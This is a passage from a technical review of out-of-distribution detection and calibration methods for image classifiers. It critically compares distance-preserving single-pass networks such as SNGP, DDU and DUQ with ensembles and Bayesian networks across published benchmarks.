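The paper's theorem also proves less than its interpretation suggests. It bounds the average gap between the nearest-neighbour distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two groups in the main directions and $\tau^2$ limits the average squared length of the features in the suppressed directions. Suppose all the training images of a class have identical features, and an unfamiliar image differs from them by 0.1 in a suppressed direction. Then $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so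 the bound is 0.04, but the actual gap is 0.1. The bound fails because the formula mixes lengths with squared lengths. Even a correct bound would not imply poor detection. In this example, the familiar images are at distance 0 and the unfamiliar one is at 0.1, so a threshold separates them perfectly.

Yang and colleagues' own measurements show that ordinary networks keep some of the signal. In 38 of 40 tests, unfamiliar images had larger components than familiar ones in the suppressed directions. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions with little variance, which may be why it wrongly flagged fewer familiar images on average (26%) than softmax confidence did (51%).

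Their remedy starts with the features of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels on a large and varied image collection. They remove the directions that separate the classes, then train a new network to predict what remains as well as the labels. This reduced the Mahalanobis detector's false alarms in ResNet-50 from 26% to 14%. Unlike spectral normalization, this method specifies which information the network should keep. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls members of a class together and pushes other classes away, raised the false alarms to 32%. This increase fits Ray's claim about compact classes and was measured on more datasets, but the training schedule also differed.

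### Pretraining as a substitute

Pretraining on a broad collection of images could make the constraint unnecessary, because the network would already represent differences that the new labels don't require. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2 directly, using the Mahalanobis distance on its features before and after fine-tuning on each dataset. The table gives the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones:

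| DINOv2 features | Images from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |

Frozen features detected a change of domain almost perfectly, and fine-tuning then removed much of this ability, as expected from the argument about irrelevant directions. But frozen features were very poor at detecting new classes from a familiar domain, with false alarms reaching 100% on colon tissue. Fine-tuning lowered the rate to 68%, which is still far too high for practical use. Pretraining is therefore a good substitute for the distance constraint when unfamiliar inputs look completely different, but a poor one when they differ only in details that matter to the task.

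Pretraining also doesn't guarantee good features after fine-tuning. The ordinary ResNet-50s in the same study started from ImageNet weights and still ended up with low-rank features. In Liu and Qin's comparison, Swin v2 classified ImageNet slightly more accurately than ViT-B/16 (82.9% against 81.1%), but every detector in the table did much worse on Swin v2.

Showing that pretraining makes the constraint redundant would require fine-tuning the same pretrained transformer with and without spectral normalization. The SNGP experiment on BERT is a limited version of this test. Spectral normalization improved detection when combined with a Gaussian process output layer, but BERT is an old model and the experiment constrained only one dense layer. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune DINOv2 with the constraint, so it is unknown whether spectral normalization would preserve the sensitivity that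 fine-tuning removed.

### Which comparisons isolate the constraint

The table shows what each comparison keeps the same and whether it includes a spectrally normalized network:

| Comparison | Same architecture | Same training data | Spectral normalization included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues, DDU density | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jimenez and Katzfuss, ResNet-18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jimenez and Katzfuss, VGG-16 | Yes | Yes | No |
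| Ray, with and without CenterLoss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ray, GOEN against other detectors | No | No | No |
| Liu and Qin, scores on the same network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Müller and Hein, with and without feature scaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues, training with DINOv2's help | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, frozen against fine-tuned DINOv2 | Yes | No | No |

Only the DDU and ResNet-18 comparisons isolate the effect of the constraint, and the ResNet-18 comparison had no room for improvement, so the DDU comparison is the better evidence. But the choice of score can affect results far more than the constraint did in the DDU comparison. On the same unconstrained ImageNet ResNet-50, Liu and Qin report an average AUROC of 0.604 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.903 for Scale. Beating an unconstrained network that uses a poorly chosen score is therefore only weak evidence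 that the constraint helps.

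## Benchmark comparisons with ensembles and Bayesian methods

A single-pass method needs only a fraction of the computation of an ensemble or a Bayesian network, so it is worth using if it detects unfamiliar inputs about as well. In the papers that introduced DUQ, SNGP and DDU, each method came close to an ensemble or beat it. Later comparisons by other researchers found much more mixed results on ImageNet.

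### The inventors' own results

The early papers mostly train on CIFAR-10 and test on the SVHN house numbers:

| Method and year | Measure | Result | Ensemble | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ, 2020 | AUROC | 0.927 | 0.933 (5 networks) | |
| SNGP, 2020 | AUPR | 0.990 | 0.964 (10 networks) | Monte Carlo dropout 0.971 |
| DDU, 2021 | AUROC | 0.979 | 0.977 (5 networks) | SNGP 0.940 |

DUE had an AUROC of 0.958 on the same pair of datasets, compared with 0.932 for a softmax network.

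DDU led the ensemble by only 0.0013 before rounding, averaged over 25 runs. When Mukhoti and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the ensemble led by 0.921 to 0.913. CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10 than house numbers do. Overall, DDU and the five-network ensemble seem about equally good on these tests.

### Why SNGP wins one comparison and loses another

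SNGP outperforms an ensemble in the SNGP paper's table but does worse than one in the DDU paper's table, although both papers use a Wide ResNet and the same two datasets. The tables differ in the evaluation metric, the uncertainty score, the ensemble size and probably the tuning.

AUPR and AUROC figures are hard to compare directly. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow bell curves of the same width, and the house numbers are the inputs to detect. An AUPR of 0.990 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97, and an AUPR of 0.964 to one of about 0.91. Under these assumptions, a higher AUPR always means a higher AUROC, so both measures rank methods in the same order.

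Ensemble size can't explain the reversal either, since the larger ensemble did worse. Size also seems to matter little for detection. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of two, five and ten networks on CIFAR-100. With images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the ensembles had AUROCs of 0.823, 0.829 and 0.826, respectively.

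The uncertainty score is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues used the score $u(x)$ described earlier, called the Dempster–Shafer score, which falls as the logits grow, while Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of the predicted probabilities for both SNGP and the ensemble. These scores can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Take ten classes, an ambiguous image with two logits of 8 and eight of 0, and an unfamiliar image with one logit of 5 and nine of 0:

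| Image | Entropy (bits) | Dempster–Shafer score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.060 |

The ambiguous image looks more suspicious by entropy, and the unfamiliar one by the Dempster–Shafer score. The Dempster–Shafer score suits SNGP because SNGP is designed so that logits shrink far from the training data. Ordinary softmax training doesn't control the overall size of the logits. If Liu and colleagues scored every method with the Dempster–Shafer score, that could explain why their ensemble and ordinary network both did so much worse than the ones Mukhoti and colleagues trained. However, Monte Carlo dropout's 0.971 doesn't fit this explanation well, because dropout also relies on ordinary logits.

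Hofman and colleagues measured how much the choice of score alone can change detection results. SNGP networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected house-number images with an AUROC of 0.884 when the score was mutual information. The AUROC fell to 0.568 when the score was a measure of disagreement that is zero whenever all the sampled predictions favour the same class. The same change lowered a deep ensemble's AUROC from 0.948 to 0.877.

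Tuning is harder to check. SNGP has a limit on the spectral norms, a prior scale and several settings for its random features. Its inventors had more reason to tune these well than a rival group did, and less reason to tune the ensemble in each table well. This is the main reason to look at tests by people who invented none of the methods being compared.

### NUQ and its tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

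Kotelevskii and colleagues compared DUQ, SNGP and DDU with an ensemble and with their own method, Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ). The comparison is independent for every method except NUQ.

NUQ works on the features of a trained network. Each training example votes for its own label, with a weight that falls with its distance from the new input. If $z$ is the new input's features, $z_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and label of training example $i$, and $k$ is a kernel such as a bell curve, the estimated probability of class $c$ is

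$$\hat p(c \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = c} k(z - z_i)}{\sum_i k(z - z_i)}$$

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimate. In practice, the program sums over only the nearest neighbours and sets the kernel width according to how accurately the votes classify the training data. On CIFAR-100, the votes matched the network's prediction for 97.5% of test images.

The probability of a wrong prediction then has two parts. One is the chance of error that would remain even if the label frequencies were known exactly, which is aleatoric. The other comes from errors in estimating those frequencies, which is epistemic. With two classes, the second part is at most twice the estimation error. For large training sets that error is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of

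$$\tau^2 = \frac{C}{N}\,\frac{\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}{q(z)}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $q(z)$ is the density of the training data at $z$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the kernel. The average absolute value of such an error is $\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so NUQ uses $2\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}$ as its epistemic score.

Unlike DDU's density, this score also depends on how much the nearby labels disagree, and that can cause trouble. Suppose there is one feature, with 50 examples of class A at 1.5 and 50 of class B at −1.5, and the kernel is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

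| Position | Density | $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 4.5 | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | 4.1 |

The score is correctly high at 10. But it rates an input at 4.5, three kernel widths outside class A, as ten times more familiar than a typical member of the class. The density there is about a ninetieth of its value at the class centre, but the labels agree so well that $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ falls even faster. If all the nearest neighbours share a label, the published formula gives a score of zero at any distance. The halfway point at 0 gets six times the score of the class centre, mostly because its label is ambiguous. NUQ's epistemic score therefore still depends on aleatoric uncertainty, although NUQ is promoted partly for separating the two.

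For the CIFAR-100 test, Kotelevskii and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with three random seeds. They scored the five-network ensemble by the entropy of its average prediction. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes, and the last row uses smoothed random noise. The table gives the AUROC:

| OOD inputs | Softmax entropy | Dropout | Ensemble | DUQ | SNGP | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
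| SVHN | 0.811 | 0.776 | 0.829 | 0.887 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| LSUN | 0.830 | 0.768 | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.837 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| Smooth noise | 0.778 | 0.633 | 0.837 | 0.911 | 0.609 | 0.971 | 0.968 |

DDU beat the ensemble by 0.056 to 0.134, much more than the variation between seeds. This is the best independent result for a distance-preserving method. DUQ's and SNGP's results are much less certain, because their standard deviations range from 0.063 to 0.125. The DUQ network also used spectral normalization, because training with the gradient penalty had failed.

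The constraint explains little of DDU's lead, however. Without spectral normalization, its AUROCs were 0.887, 0.913 and 0.957, still far above the ensemble's. The lead must come mostly from scoring inputs by density rather than entropy. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, so plenty of familiar images have high entropy, which hurts both the ensemble and the single softmax network.

NUQ and DDU score almost the same because NUQ used a Gaussian mixture for $q(z)$ here, much as DDU does. When Kotelevskii and colleagues estimated the density with a bell-curve kernel instead, NUQ's AUROCs fell to 0.844, 0.882 and 0.855. On ImageNet, a kernel worked better than the mixture, so they switched to it. In both cases, they seem to have chosen the density estimate by its performance on the OOD test data, which favours NUQ.

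The ImageNet test used two OOD sets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-O contains photographs of other classes:

| OOD inputs | Softmax entropy | Ensemble | DUQ | SNGP | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.850 | 0.801 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.291 | 0.519 | 0.714 | 0.758 | 0.741 | 0.824 |

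On ImageNet-O, every single-pass method that measures distance beat the ensemble by about 0.2 or more. But the photographs in ImageNet-O were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and these detectors also use a ResNet-50. This is why softmax entropy scores far below chance. The dataset fairly shows that softmax confidence can fail, but it is a poor basis for ranking confidence-based methods against distance-based ones. On ImageNet-R, which has no such bias towards high-confidence images, the ensemble beat DUQ and DDU and was about level with SNGP.

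NUQ's score of 0.995 on ImageNet-R is unusually high and needs independent confirmation. The next best method, which averages the network's predictions over several altered copies of each image, scored 0.858. The ImageNet table doesn't report variation between runs, and the same paper lists two different values for DDU on ImageNet-R, 0.801 and 0.742.

The ensemble's result also depends on the uncertainty score. Switching from entropy to mutual information, which is supposed to be the better measure of epistemic uncertainty, raised the ensemble's AUROC on ImageNet-O from 0.519 to 0.591 but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 0.844 to 0.761.

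Kotelevskii and colleagues expected NUQ to outperform DDU most clearly when training data are scarce, because DDU needs enough examples to fit a Gaussian. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer for text, on small fractions of several datasets. NUQ always detected unfamiliar sentences at least as well as plain softmax confidence, but DDU sometimes did worse. SNGP did better than NUQ on one dataset and much worse on another.

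### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained each for another 50 epochs. The methods include DDU, SNGP, a version of SNGP without spectral normalization, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Laplace approximation. DUQ ran into memory and stability problems, so it appears only in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

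Their OOD inputs are ImageNet test photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, at the second of five severity levels. These corruptions reduced accuracy by 27% but did not change the correct labels, so detecting them is a different task from detecting new classes.

DDU was the worst method, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues was the best, but it had an unfair advantage because it learned its layer weights from images with exactly these corruptions. At the third severity level, deep ensembles overtook it, as did shallow ensembles, which share one feature extractor and have several output layers. These two remained the best up to the highest level.

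The comparison isn't entirely fair to DDU. For each method that produces several predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 ways to turn them into a score and reported the best, while DDU had only its density. That density is also hard to estimate on ImageNet, as on CIFAR-100, because there are fewer training images per class (about 1,280) than features (2,048). A poor result may therefore reflect a badly estimated Gaussian rather than collapsed features.

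The benchmark was designed mainly to test whether methods can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues split the entropy of each method's average prediction into expected entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. They then compared how the two parts rank images, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The two parts mostly gave the same ranking, with a correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for all 12 methods to which the split applies, including SNGP and deep ensembles. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

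This finding weakens a common argument for ensembles, that the split isolates epistemic uncertainty. It supports the idea behind DDU, which measures unfamiliarity with a density and ambiguity with softmax entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend a similar separation. They found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the score of an ordinary softmax network. But a low correlation is useful only if each score also measures its own quantity well, and DDU's density did not do so in this test.

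They also trained on 10% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and compared the average uncertainty on the test set. Only the epistemic part should fall with more data:

| Method | Part | 10% of data | 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Aleatoric | 0.235 | 0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | Epistemic | 0.161 | 0.037 |
| SNGP | Aleatoric | 0.201 | 0.058 |
| SNGP | Epistemic | 0.016 | 0.000 |

The epistemic part fell, as it should, but the aleatoric part also fell by about two-thirds or more. With little data, both methods therefore count much of the uncertainty caused by the lack of data as ambiguity in the images. SNGP does this more than the ensemble, since its epistemic part is less than a tenth of the total even with 10% of the data. This agrees with the earlier analysis of its output layer, in which the variance nearly vanishes as the number of training examples grows.

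A method's rank on CIFAR-10 is also a weak predictor of its rank on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of method and score by OOD detection on each dataset, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.37. Most of the inventors' evidence for distance-preserving networks comes from CIFAR.

### The probly benchmark

The benchmark that Hofman and colleagues ran with their *probly* library is the most useful of the independent tests, because its OOD images show new kinds of object and nobody chose them to fool the network under test. They compared 23 methods, generally with the settings from the original papers, and averaged over three runs. For ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it further, and for CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The near-OOD column for CIFAR-10 uses CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD column averages handwritten digits, house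 numbers, textures and photographs of places. SNGP is the only distance-preserving method with a Gaussian process in these tables, which don't include DUE. DUQ appears only for CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
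| DUQ | | | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The CIFAR-10 columns, which come from a smaller network and different programmers, confirm what Mukhoti and colleagues reported. DDU was almost level with the ensemble on near OOD and slightly ahead on far OOD. DUQ and SNGP both did worse than the ordinary network they are supposed to improve on.

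DDU did well on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where it was slightly better than the ordinary network on far OOD, much worse on near OOD, and worse than the ensemble on both. The results for frozen DINOv2 features were similar, in that the Mahalanobis distance easily detected a change of domain but usually missed new classes from a familiar domain. SNGP did worse than the ensemble on all four ImageNet OOD sets, with gaps ranging from 0.027 on NINCO to 0.073 on Textures.

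Temperature scaling, a much simpler single-pass method that puts no constraint on the layers, also beat both of them. With an ordinary network, it reached 0.788 on near OOD and 0.803 on far OOD.

The ImageNet results probably understate how well ensembles perform. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training, so their predictions had less room to differ than those of networks trained from scratch. Starting from pretrained weights may also hurt DDU and SNGP, because the network was pretrained without spectral normalization and had only 20 epochs to adapt to it. Hofman and colleagues kept SNGP's spectral normalization limit at 6, the value from the original SNGP paper, and didn't tune it for this network.

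The labels "near" and "far" OOD don't always match how hard a dataset is to detect. The ensemble's AUROC was higher on NINCO (0.849), a near-OOD dataset, than on the far-OOD datasets Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815). It was lowest on SSB-hard (0.717), which is also near OOD.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It finds the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class, and forms the set of all distributions within those ranges. Its epistemic score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy in that set. Suppose nine networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and one predicts (0.01, 0.99). The mutual information is 0.41 bits, because nine of the ten agree. The credal score is 0.92 bits, the same as if the networks had split evenly, so one disagreeing network is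 enough to flag the input.

This change of score raised the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.024 without additional training. As a result, DDU went from narrowly leading on far OOD for CIFAR-10 to trailing by 0.017. Papers that report an ensemble's result with only one score can therefore understate how well it can perform.

### What an ensemble can represent

In theory, ensembles help because training data often support several explanations, and one network learns only one of them. Suppose all examples of class A are near (1, 1) and all examples of class B are near (−1, −1). One classifier might use the first coordinate and another the second, and both would fit the data perfectly. For a new input at (1, −1), the first classifier predicts A and the second predicts B. If each is 99% confident, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Neither classifier's output alone would show that the other answer fits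 the data equally well.

A distance-preserving network would also flag (1, −1) as unusual, since it is at a distance of 2 from both groups, but it would not show that the two labels are competing. Irrelevant variables can also easily obscure this distance, as in the earlier example with 1,000 of them, whereas ensemble members that ignore those variables would still disagree.

SNGP and DUE can represent some competing explanations because a Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, but these functions all use the same features. If the feature extractor has dropped an input coordinate, no function of the features can depend on it. Each member of a deep ensemble has its own feature extractor, so one member may keep a coordinate that another drops.

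Results from Hofman and colleagues suggest that the advantage of full ensembles comes from these separate feature extractors. They tested a "subensemble", with ten output layers trained on the features of one network. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information had an AUROC of 0.502 on near OOD and 0.498 on far OOD, which is chance level, while the full ensemble had 0.901 and 0.928. The ten layers apparently learn nearly the same function from identical features. Shallow ensembles did well in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, but not because their output layers disagreed. When scored by mutual information, which measures that disagreement, instead of their best score, they fell to the level of an ordinary network.

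Advocates of single-pass methods can reasonably reply that separate networks don't necessarily find different explanations. In the example above, linear classifiers trained by gradient descent from small starting weights all learn to use the sum of the two coordinates. For the input (1, −1) the sum is zero, so every member predicts an even split, giving an entropy of 1 bit but zero mutual information. For the input (10, 10), all the members confidently predict A, although it is far from all the training data. A distance-based score would flag both inputs. The two-moons experiment in the DUQ paper showed the same failure of ensembles in real networks.

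Detecting an unfamiliar input doesn't require identifying the competing explanations. A system that refers unfamiliar cases to a doctor only has to recognize them, and one good distance measure may be enough for that. Identifying the alternatives becomes more useful when the system has to act on its predictions or choose which data to collect next.

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that SNGP could also be used to build ensembles, in which each member is distance-aware and different members can learn different features. Such an ensemble loses SNGP's computational advantage because every member needs its own forward pass.

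### Bayesian inference does not guarantee detection

A Bayesian neural network averages over every setting of its weights that fits the data, which is meant to capture uncertainty where the data don't determine the prediction. In the *probly* benchmark, it did not detect OOD inputs better than an ordinary network on either dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it was clearly worse, even with 100 sampled weight settings per prediction.

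One possible reason is that the network in that benchmark approximated the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, which can be far from the true posterior. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that even exact inference need not help. Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the network's architecture and the prior on its weights, and Bayes' rule does not ensure that this prior gives high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

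Even exact Bayesian inference can be confident far from the data if the prior rules out the possibility that distant inputs behave differently. Suppose the possible functions are $f(x) = w\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$, where $w$ has a standard normal prior, and the only observation is at $x = 1$ with a noise variance of 0.1. The observation reduces the variance of $w$ from 1 to about 0.09. Since $f(1000)$ also equals $w$, the model is as certain at 1,000 as it is at 1, which is correct given the prior.

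Henning and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks because Bayesian inference in them can be done exactly, using a Gaussian process. The kernel of that process depends on the network's architecture, and common architectures gave uncertainties that didn't follow the distribution of the training data. Small finite networks behaved similarly when the researchers sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

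Under an RBF kernel's prior, function values at distant points are almost unrelated. SNGP and DUE build this assumption into the output layer, so they don't rely on the architecture to provide it. But the kernel measures distance between features, so the assumption's usefulness depends on how well the features preserve distances between inputs. Because the prior treats every distant input as unknown, the model also has low confidence on distant inputs that it could classify correctly, such as the coloured digits that Charpentier and colleagues used.

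## Calibration under shifted data, and trials in applied settings

Most of the benchmarks so far test whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. In practice, inputs often change gradually, for example when a lens gets dirty or evening falls. A classifier may still recognise a truck in a slightly blurred photograph. The user then needs the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy at that level of blur.

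Calibration under shifted data is harder than detection because it depends on the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose two classifiers receive the same blurred photographs, and one gets 90% of them right while the other gets 60%. A detector that scores every blurred photograph above every sharp one has an AUROC of 1 in both cases. But the average confidence should be 0.9 for the first classifier and 0.6 for the second, and the photographs' distance from the training data doesn't determine which value is correct.

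A network can also lower its confidence too much on shifted data. If the more accurate classifier shrank its logits on blurred photographs until all ten classes had almost equal probabilities, its predictions would stay the same and 90% of them would still be right. But its confidence would be barely above 0.1, so its calibration error on those photographs would be about 0.8, even though its confidence would separate them from sharp ones very well.

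### Confidence on corrupted photographs

Liu and colleagues measured calibration on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, copies of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five severities. They used the same Wide ResNets as in their OOD tests, with ten in the ensemble.

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, clean CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
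|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 72.9% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.239 |
| Spectral normalization only | 72.5% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.272 |
| Gaussian process only | 71.7% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.166 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| DUQ | 71.6% | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.281 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.0% | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.202 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.138 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, SNGP's calibration error was about 40% lower than the plain network's. It was practically equal to the ensemble's, given that SNGP's results varied by 0.012 between runs. Assuming the errors come from overconfidence, the plain network was on average about 88% confident and 73% accurate, while SNGP was still clearly overconfident at about 84% and 75%.

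On corrupted CIFAR-10, spectral normalization and the Gaussian process each increased the calibration error when used alone, but using them together reduced it. This is the strongest sign in these data that the two parts work together as the theory predicts. DUQ also measures distance, but its calibration was worse than the plain network's on both datasets.

The ensemble still gave better probabilities than SNGP overall. Its log loss, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, was 0.815 on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 0.935 for SNGP, and 2.281 on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 2.626.

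The comparison omits a plain network with temperature scaling, an alternative that takes little compute. With temperature scaling on the same architecture, Mukhoti and colleagues got a calibration error of 0.0085 on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 0.018 for SNGP. Temperature scaling can therefore account for a gain of this size on familiar images. It is unknown how much of SNGP's advantage on corrupted images it would match.

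Because DDU leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, a system that uses it has to reject low-density inputs as a separate step. Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well the density distinguishes corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones at each severity, in a Wide ResNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet. They present the results as graphs, and report that DDU beat the other single-pass methods with every architecture. (In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, DDU was the worst method at detecting corruption.)

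A high AUROC on this test doesn't show that the density is useful for deciding which predictions to trust. Mildly corrupted images are often still easy to classify, so a detector that flags all of them would reject many correct predictions.

### Separating right predictions from wrong ones

Postels and colleagues tested whether a classifier's wrong predictions get higher uncertainty scores than its correct ones as images degrade. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker property than the one ECE measures. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, because most single-pass scores aren't probabilities. A classifier that was 99% confident in every correct answer and 98% confident in every wrong one would get a perfect result.

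One of their two measures is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. The other, rAULC, is based on sorting predictions from most to least certain:

1. For each fraction $q$ of the data, compute the accuracy $F(q)$ on the most certain predictions and divide it by the accuracy $F_R(q)$ that a random order would give.
2. Average these ratios and subtract 1, so that a random order scores 0.
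3. Divide by the result for a perfect order, in which all the right predictions come before the wrong ones.

Suppose four predictions, sorted this way, are right, right, wrong and right. The accuracies over the first one, two, three and four predictions are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, while a random order gives 0.75 on average. The ratios of these accuracies to 0.75 have a mean of 1.139, which leaves 0.139 after subtracting 1. A perfect order would give 0.25, so the rAULC is 0.139 / 0.25, or 0.56. The AUROC is 0.67, because the wrong prediction is less certain than two of the three right ones. A negative rAULC means the score sorts predictions worse than a random order does.

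They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five runs per method, and tested them on the corrupted versions of both datasets. Besides DUQ, SNGP and DDU, they included three methods designed to keep information in the features without tying it to input distance. MIR adds a reconstruction loss, like the one Charpentier and colleagues tested. DCU uses contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same picture. PostNet learns the density of each class with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can compute exact densities. For each single-pass method, they chose the constraint strength that minimized validation loss.

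| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | rAULC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | rAULC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | | |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
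| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble did best. SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy on every measure, and DDU was clearly the worst. DUQ's training did not converge on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to noisy class centres.

SNGP's result agrees with the calibration errors above. The SNGP paper includes calibration results on corrupted CIFAR, which Postels and colleagues overlook when they say that its calibration tests used only familiar data.

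DDU's poor result fits the earlier two-feature example, in which the density halfway between the classes was almost as high as at a class centre. Measuring uncertainty by density makes a prediction there look safe, even though both classes are equally likely, and makes an unusual but recognisable image look risky. Postels and colleagues give much the same explanation. SNGP takes its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, which DDU's density does not use.

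The test was partly unfair to DDU, because Postels and colleagues scored it by density alone and left out its softmax entropy. Their networks were also weak, with accuracies of about 88% on clean CIFAR-10 and 61% on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 96% and 81% in DDU's original paper. A weaker network makes more mistakes on familiar images, and density isn't meant to find those. But the test also favored density by pooling clean images with damaged ones at all five severities. Mistakes become more common as damage increases, so a score that only rose with damage would have received some credit.

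Later results suggest that softmax scores are hard to beat at this task even on uncorrupted images. Hofman and colleagues had ResNet-50 classifiers abstain on their most uncertain ImageNet images and measured accuracy on the rest. An ordinary network was highly competitive, and PostNet was consistently worse.

### Street scenes

Trials outside standard image classification come closer to practical use, but the ones described here all test uncertainty scores on recorded or simulated data. None of them tests a deployed system that acts on those scores.

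Postels and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, which a self-driving car could use to find its way. In this task, a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road or pedestrian. They used a 50-layer residual network and treated each pixel as a separate classification problem. For SNGP, they applied one Gaussian process to the features at every position. For DDU and MIR, they fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the features, one for each class. They then computed the density on the network's coarse grid and interpolated it to the full image. DUQ did not converge on this task.

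Cityscapes-C consists of street photographs with the same artificial corruptions as before. For a more realistic shift, they created CARLA-C with a driving simulator. The training images came from four simulated towns at midday. The test images lowered the sun from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, in steps of 5 degrees at first and 1 degree near dusk, and added rain in four steps. These are the results for separating right pixels from wrong ones:

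| Method | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | AUROC, CARLA-C | rAULC, CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
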